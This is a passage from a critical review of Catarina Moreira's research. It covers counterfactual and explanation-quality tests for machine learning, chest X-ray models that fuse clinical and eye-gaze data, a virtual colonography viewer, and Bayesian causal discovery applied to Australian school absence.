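The researchers ran the algorithms on a decision tree (which a person can read), a random forest (which combines many trees) and a neural network. Their five datasets covered income, credit, criminal reoffending, diabetes and breast cancer, though they report results on the first three for only DiCE and Prototype. For each combination, they took 20 cases and ran the algorithm five times on each. They measured how far each counterfactual was from the original record, how many features it changed, how often the algorithm found one, and how long it took.

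Growing Spheres found the closest counterfactuals, but the authors judged DiCE the best overall. DiCE always found a counterfactual, in a fifth of a second or less. Prototype succeeded in only 10% to 60% of runs and took more than four minutes per explanation on random forests.

One diabetes case shows why the authors did not simply choose the closest answers. The model had predicted diabetes for a 34-year-old woman with seven pregnancies and a body mass index of 34. Growing Spheres changed only her age, to 39, implying that she would not have diabetes if she were five years older. Wachter's method changed her age to 81, her body mass index to 67 and her pregnancies to 17. DiCE, with age and pregnancies locked, reduced her skin thickness from 33 to 9.9.

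Moreira and her co-authors conclude that distance alone is a poor measure of quality and that researchers should also inspect the explanations themselves. The example supports this conclusion, although DiCE's answer is only somewhat better than the others. The authors defend it by noting that skin thickness correlates with insulin resistance. But thinning a patient's skin would not treat her diabetes, and they had said in their earlier review that correlation was not enough.

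A second conclusion, that the type of model has no significant effect on the counterfactuals, conflicts with the paper's own results. This table gives the average number of features changed:

| Algorithm and dataset | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres, breast cancer (30 features) | 1.73 | 7.36 | 12.06 |
| Growing Spheres, diabetes (8 features) | 1.25 | 3.56 | 5.17 |
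| DiCE, breast cancer | 2.43 | 7.40 | 2.46 |
| DiCE, diabetes | 1.53 | 1.86 | 1.66 |
| Prototype, breast cancer | 29.60 | 29.60 | 29.60 |
| Wachter's method, breast cancer | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |

Growing Spheres changed seven times as many features for the neural network as for the decision tree on the breast cancer data. An explanation with 12 changes is much harder to use than one with two, and the paper states elsewhere that decision trees produce the best counterfactuals. For the two algorithms in the last two rows, all the distances on the breast cancer data are also identical to two decimal places across the three models. Separate searches on three different models would be unlikely to give the same results, so there may be an error in the experiment or the table.

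The same problem of closeness arises with inputs altered slightly to make a model err. A change to a photograph counts as small if people can't see it, but there is no equally obvious standard for a row in a table. A 2025 paper by He, Stevens, Moreira and colleagues measured how often altered rows changed the model's answer while still fitting the statistical pattern of the real data.

### Tests of fidelity and stability

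The lab also studied whether explanations describe the model correctly. Renuka Sindhgatta, Ouyang and Moreira had already used LIME in 2020 to inspect models that predict the outcome of a business process. According to Chou and colleagues, the three researchers found several biases, including data leakage, where a model has access to information that reveals the answer. LIME helped them find these faults, but an explanation can do this reliably only if it is accurate.

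Mythreyi Velmurugan studied this question in her doctorate at QUT, with Ouyang, Sindhgatta and Moreira among her co-authors. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) proposed measures of explanation quality and applied them to process predictions. The tests were "functionally grounded", meaning a computer can run them without human participants. QUT's page *Dr Mythreyi Velmurugan* lists two papers from 2021, one on the fidelity of explanations and the other on their stability.

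An explanation has fidelity if the features it marks as important are the ones the model relies on. One way to check is to see whether altering those features changes the prediction more than altering others does. An explanation method is stable if repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation. LIME can be unstable because it generates its nearby cases at random. A stable method can still give the same wrong explanation every time.

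Fidelity is difficult to test on a black box because nobody knows the correct explanation. In a 2023 paper, *Through the looking glass*, Velmurugan, Ouyang, Sindhgatta and Moreira tested explanation methods on transparent models. A researcher can read the real reasons for a prediction directly from a decision tree, for example, and compare them with the explanation. However, a method may work on a simple model and still fail on the complicated ones that need explaining.

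The group also tried to avoid the problem by designing models that are easier to interpret. In 2022 Bemali Wickramanayake, Ouyang, Moreira and others published a process-prediction model that uses attention, a mechanism that weights each part of the input. These weights are part of the model's own calculation, whereas LIME approximates the model from outside.

The work on testing led to *Developing guidelines for functionally-grounded evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence using tabular data* by Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), with Moreira as the last of six authors. They drew 20 criteria from earlier research. They were concerned that many explanation methods were designed for images and text, and that researchers rarely check them on tables of data, where the choice of test may itself affect the result. For instance, to see what happens without a person's income, a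 tester has to replace it with another number, and the choice of number can change the score.

### Testing explanations on users

The researchers did not test LINDA-BN, the benchmark's counterfactuals or the process explanations with the doctors and managers who might use them. This is a common omission. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) identified five deficits in how researchers evaluate counterfactual methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*. The user study *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022) shows that tests with users are possible in the lab's own field.

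Medicine has the same gap. Charles Darwin University's *First "hype cycle" of AI development put tech above humans* (2026) reports on a review of research from 2017 to 2023 on explainable AI in biomedical sensing and imaging. SHAP appeared in 77% of the studies, which the reviewers attribute to its convenience rather than its effectiveness. Niusha Shafiabady, one of the reviewers, said very few studies compared SHAP with other methods and even fewer checked whether clinicians could interpret its explanations correctly. Academics from UTS took part in the review, but the announcement does not mention Moreira.

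There is a good argument for running the computer tests first. They need few resources, can be repeated, and can find faults that users would miss. A doctor cannot tell when a convincing explanation misdescribes the model, and may trust a wrong prediction more because of it. But an accurate explanation can still be useless to its reader.

Causal explanations also need testing on people. Chou and colleagues cite experiments by Min Zheng and co-authors in which causal information helped people make better decisions if they knew nothing about the task, but did not help those who already had some knowledge of it. Doctors and loan officers have such knowledge of their work. In their review, Chou and colleagues still treat causal grounding as necessary for good explanations. They found only one article that had used Holzinger's scale for measuring causability.

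A suitable experiment for LINDA-BN would show doctors the same predictions with and without the four verdicts and count how many of the model's errors the doctors caught in each case. The verdicts could easily do harm, because most of the diabetes model's errors received the verdict "high confidence".

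## Medical imaging and education policy, 2022 to 2026

Moreira became interested in medical AI while at QUT. Much of the work that followed was with Joaquim Jorge, who co-wrote the 2021 review of counterfactual explanations. Jorge is a professor at Instituto Superior Técnico and a researcher at INESC-ID, where he works on computer graphics and how people interact with computers.

### The UNESCO Chair

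In 2022 the University of Lisbon established a UNESCO Chair on Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality, a research and teaching programme that carries the UN agency's name. Extended reality covers virtual and augmented reality. According to INESC-ID's *Joaquim Jorge leads new UNESCO Chair on Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality*, the programme links thirty institutions and aims to connect distant hospitals so that specialists can advise and train colleagues remotely.

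Moreira's formal role in the chair is doubtful. According to her University of Technology Sydney profile, she is co-chair and pitched for the chair with Jorge, but INESC-ID names only Jorge as leader. UNESCO (2026) also names only him in its list of chairs dated 19 May, even though many other entries name two or more people. "Co-chair" is therefore probably a title used within the project. She may still have helped to win the chair, and several of her imaging papers acknowledge its support.

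### X-rays with clinical data

Radiologists told Moreira's group that they could not assess a chest X-ray accurately without information about the patient. Most programs that detect disease in X-rays use only the image. Hsieh, Nobre and colleagues (2023), in *MDF-Net for abnormality detection by fusing X-rays with clinical data*, built a model that uses both the image and the patient's clinical data. Chihcheng Hsieh was a research student at QUT, two of the co-authors worked in the imaging department of a Lisbon hospital group, and Moreira was the last of the eight authors.

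MDF-Net builds on Mask R-CNN, a standard program for finding objects in pictures. Mask R-CNN first marks rectangular regions that might contain something, then classifies what is in each one. MDF-Net adds ten facts about the patient at both stages: age, gender, temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, two blood pressure readings, pain and urgency.

The first stage works on grids of numbers that the program extracts from the X-ray, so the ten facts have to take the same form. MDF-Net learns to expand them into a "pseudo-image" as large as the X-ray, extracts a matching grid from it and adds the two grids number by number. At the second stage, it attaches the clinical data to the description of each proposed region.

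The data came from a Boston hospital, and radiologists had marked the abnormal areas. Only 670 cases had everything the researchers needed. They trained the models to find five kinds of abnormality, including an enlarged heart outline and fluid in the lungs, and obtained these results:

| | X-ray alone | X-ray and clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 19.6% | 31.7% |
| Average recall | 53.9% | 54.8% |
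| False alarms | 231 | 148 |
| Missed abnormalities | 53 | 51 |

Recall is the share of real abnormalities that the model finds. Average precision is high when the model ranks real abnormalities above false alarms. With the clinical data, the model raised over a third fewer false alarms but missed about as many abnormalities. Hsieh and colleagues state that their method improved recall by 24% over the baseline, a figure that does not fit their main results.

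Their tests of each stage help explain the pattern. When the clinical data entered only at the second stage, precision rose by 2.6 percentage points but recall fell by 4.5. At that stage, the model can use the data to reject a region but not to find a new one. Adding the data at the first stage alone gave the highest recall of any version.

The researchers also compared the model with the radiologists' judgement. The radiologists considered temperature and breathing rate more useful than heart rate for finding abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Temperature and breathing rate were also more useful than heart rate in models that received gender and one of these measurements. When the models also received the patient's age, however, temperature was the least useful of the three.

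The gain in precision is large, but it comes from a small set of patients at one hospital. A useful control would be to give the model another patient's clinical data. If precision still improved, the gain would be due to the extra network rather than the patient's details. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs testing on larger datasets and other populations. Other researchers have continued in this direction. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) describes a model that combines several views of the chest with vital signs and the doctor's reason for ordering the scan.

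### Where radiologists look

The group also tried to use radiologists' eye movements, since an expert's gaze might point a model towards disease. In the first attempt, *Integrating Eye-Gaze Data into CXR DL Approaches*, Luís, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) extended a version of Mask R-CNN with maps of where radiologists had looked, but the model performed worse. Their averages for the new model are in the wrong columns, but the results for each abnormality show that recall fell from 46% to 25% and precision from 15% to 12%. They blamed noise in the recordings, which included glances at the on-screen controls.

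A separate 2023 study by Moreira and others suggested a remedy. It found that the radiologists in the recordings looked more at suspicious areas while describing an X-ray aloud than while first examining it in silence. *EyeXNet* (2024), by Hsieh, Luís and colleagues, therefore used only the eye movements made during speech. It turned each pause of the gaze into a blurred spot, brighter for longer pauses, and combined the resulting map with the X-ray by adding grids of numbers, as in MDF-Net.

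They used 2,122 pairs of X-rays and gaze maps for training, 455 for validation and 455 for testing. To check that the result did not depend on one network design, they tried eight image-recognition networks, each with and without the gaze maps. The table shows the share of abnormalities found, averaged over four false-alarm limits ranging from 0.5 to 4 per image.

| Network | X-ray alone | X-ray and gaze |
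|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.720 | 0.745 |
| ResNet18 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.820 | 0.775 |
| EfficientNetB5 | 0.787 | 0.791 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.786 | 0.803 |
| ConvNextNet | 0.797 | 0.808 |
| VGG16 | 0.798 | 0.817 |
| RegNet | 0.688 | 0.782 |

Gaze improved this score for seven of the eight networks, but DenseNet without gaze had the highest score. The average gain was two percentage points, and more than half of that came from RegNet, the weakest network. The researchers emphasise average recall, which gaze improved for five networks, and average precision, which it improved for six. They do not report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. ConvNextNet with gaze, which they considered the most suitable combination, found 945 of 1,534 abnormalities and raised about five false alarms for each one it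 found.

EyeXNet needs a gaze map for every new X-ray, so a radiologist must already have examined the image and begun to describe what is wrong with it. The model therefore receives a strong hint from someone who may already have found the abnormality. An aim of the earlier paper was to help places with too few radiologists, which this design cannot do. Other researchers have used gaze only in training, so the finished model needs just the X-ray. In one such study, which both papers describe, the model was no more accurate than one trained without gaze, but it could also show which areas mattered.

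The labels used as reference answers were also uncertain, so a model's correct diagnosis could be scored as an error. Two radiologists, with more than 15 and 25 years of experience, reviewed the images on which EyeXNet had done best and worst, and their diagnoses seldom matched the labels. They complained of dark images, patients at awkward angles and, again, missing clinical information. The team then compared the labels with the original hospital reports and found disagreements in over 30% of cases, though some of these may be mistakes by the program used to read the reports.

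Interest in the method has continued. *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, a review of research up to April 2025, covers 41 studies. Some use gaze data to check whether a model focuses on the same parts of an image as an expert. This use is closer to Moreira's earlier work on explanation.

### The virtual colonography viewer

Moreira also worked with Jorge and others on software for examining the colon in virtual reality. A computer builds a three-dimensional model of the colon from CT images of the patient's abdomen, and a doctor wearing a headset moves through the model looking for growths. Doctors can already examine such models on an ordinary screen, but it takes a long time.

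*Immersive Virtual Colonography Viewer for Colon Growths Diagnosis* (2024), by João Serras, Andrew Duchowski, Isabel Nobre, Moreira, Anderson Maciel and Jorge, presents the viewer's design and a think-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking as they use a system. Such a study is good for finding confusing controls, but establishing whether doctors find more growths with the headset would require a comparison with the desktop method on the same patients. Moreira told UTS that the technology could replace an "invasive and horrible process", but this is true only of the search, because a doctor who finds a growth usually still has to remove it with an ordinary colonoscopy.

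### From explanation to causal discovery

Moreira's other main project after QUT was her work for Thrive, the programme on school attendance. It concerned real-world causes, such as whether poor sleep keeps children away from school. When she explained her move to UTS, she said that without causality "we will never have true trustworthy AI". She was referring to what causes a machine to reach a decision. The two problems share some mathematics, but progress in identifying real-world causes does not by itself explain a black-box model.

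The main result was *Bayesian causal discovery for policy decision making*, a paper by Moreira, Nguyen and colleagues published in the journal *Data & Policy* in 2025. It uses causal discovery to find the arrows in a Bayesian network. The Paul Ramsay Foundation, an Australian charity, funded the paper.

There are far too many possible networks to check one by one. Five variables allow 29,281 different DAGs, six allow 3,781,503, and twelve, the number in the school study, allow about $5 \times 10^{26}$. Many algorithms search for the single best one. Moreira and colleagues argue that this is risky for policy, because several DAGs may fit almost equally well and recommend different actions. They instead give each graph $G$ a probability in light of the data $D$:

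$$P(G \mid D) \propto P(D \mid G)\,P(G)$$

The last term is how plausible the graph was before considering the data, which lets experts contribute what they know. The other term on the right measures how well the graph accounts for the data. Nobody can calculate the probability of every graph, so a program moves from one graph to another and, over a long run, visits each in proportion to its probability. The probability of an arrow is then the share of visits that are to graphs containing it.

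Data alone cannot always determine the direction of an arrow in a DAG. In the example of the illness and the X-ray shadow, the arrow runs from the illness to the shadow. Someone could reverse it and fill in new tables that give every combination of the two exactly the same probability as before. No number of patient records could distinguish the two versions, although only one correctly predicts what would happen if a doctor cured the illness. DAGs that imply the same independencies among variables form an equivalence class, and choosing between them takes outside knowledge or an experiment.

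### A test with a known answer

The researchers first invented a small society in which they knew what caused what. Its five variables were single parenthood, low income, leaving school before the end of Year 12, unemployment and poor mental health. Single parenthood and low income led to leaving school early, which led to unemployment.

They then tried to recover this structure from simulated data. Linear regression, which predicts one variable from the others, linked unfinished school to unemployment and mental health and missed both real causes. This is a weak test of regression because the researchers included the consequences of leaving school among the possible explanations. An analyst who knew that unemployment came later would have left it out. The PC algorithm, a standard method that produces a single graph, also missed several arrows in the true graph.

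The Bayesian method gave the true graph a high probability, but it gave similar probabilities to 19 others, often with some arrows reversed. This supports the case against relying on a single graph, but it may also leave policymakers with a list of conflicting causal explanations.

One arrow in the paper, from unemployment to unfinished school, seems to point the wrong way. The paper gives it a probability of 0.53 and interprets it as a possible influence of unemployment on education. But in its description of the simulation, schooling affects employment, and the paper lists an arrow from unfinished school to unemployment among those the PC algorithm missed. Either the method slightly favoured the wrong direction, or the researchers misread their own table of arrows.

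The mistake matters because the authors then use this arrow as a policy example, suggesting that a strong link from unemployment to unfinished school would justify reducing unemployment to improve education. In the simulated society, reducing unemployment would not keep any more students in school. The authors warn elsewhere that data alone may not settle an arrow's direction, as this example shows.

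### School absence in Australia

The real data came from the Longitudinal Study of Australian Children, which followed two groups of children from 2004 to 2016. Moreira and colleagues used 20,890 observations of 10,090 children and reduced each observation to 12 yes-or-no variables. These included the family's finances, whether the parents were employed, the child's sleep, health and enjoyment of school, and whether a teacher reported frequent absence.

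In the most probable graph, enjoyment of school and general health are close to absence. Family finances, parents' employment and sleep problems affect absence through these two. The five most probable graphs are very similar and together account for 80% of the probability. The authors conclude that there is little uncertainty about the causes of absence in this dataset, and that programmes to make school more enjoyable are unlikely to have a lasting effect unless someone also deals with the problems at home.

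The paper treats parents' employment as a root cause of absence, but its description of the graph also links the two directly. It names health and enjoyment as the two most important factors in an ordinary regression run for comparison, yet the largest coefficient in the table, 1.17, is for parents without work. With the other factors held equal, the odds of frequent absence were about 3.2 times as high for these children. This result supports the paper's wider point that causes outside school matter, but weakens its division into immediate and root causes.

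The 80% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, for several reasons:

- It assumes that no unmeasured factor affects two of the variables. The child's age is not among the 12, though it could plausibly affect sleep, television viewing and enjoyment of school.
- There are about two observations per child. If the method counts them as independent, it will be too confident.
- The researchers pooled the survey years, which discards information about what happened first.
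- The program took 100,000 steps through the possible graphs, compared with 300,000 in the far smaller simulation. Only in the simulation could the researchers check its answers against exact ones.

The graph alone is not enough to support the policy conclusion. If poor finances reduce a child's enjoyment, and less enjoyment leads to more absence, then a programme that raises enjoyment should improve attendance even if the family stays poor. The benefit might fade as money troubles wear the child down again, but the researchers would need to follow children through such a programme to find out. They say their analysis partly explains why past policies failed, but they did not evaluate any policy.

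Moreira and her co-authors are more careful in other passages. They call the school study a "proof of concept only", say that causes probably differ between groups and over time, and note that observational data cannot separate causation from association. A trial could test the proposed causal links directly. Moreira also co-authored a 2024 paper on social policy trials that adapt as results come in.

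Thrive has since shifted its emphasis. Its latest finding, reported in UTS's *There's a mathematical formula for finishing school well* (2025), is that a sense of belonging may matter more than grades or family background for finishing school well. Belonging was not one of the 12 variables in the *Data & Policy* paper, so the network in that paper could not have shown how important it is. The announcement names Sally Cripps, a co-author of the paper, as head of the UTS team and does not mention Moreira. According to UTS's *About Thrive*, the programme continues to test and refine such findings with schools and communities.

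### Public views on AI

Moreira gave her clearest public statement about AI in a 2024 interview with UTS. She recalled volunteering in Portugal at a Ronald McDonald House, which lodges the families of sick children, and looking after a boy whose brother had cancer. The boy had robots and other toys but only wanted her to read him a book. She called this a turning point that led her to favour "human-centred AI", which supports people, over a "dominant AI".

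Her imaging papers take a similar position. The MDF-Net paper says that such tools should support health professionals, not replace them, and *EyeXNet* is presented as a first step towards human-centred deep learning. Both projects consulted radiologists, but neither measured whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the software.

Moreira does not take a position in the interview or these papers on how governments should regulate AI or on large-scale risks from it. *EyeXNet* mentions European requirements for explainable AI in medicine, but only as background to its design.
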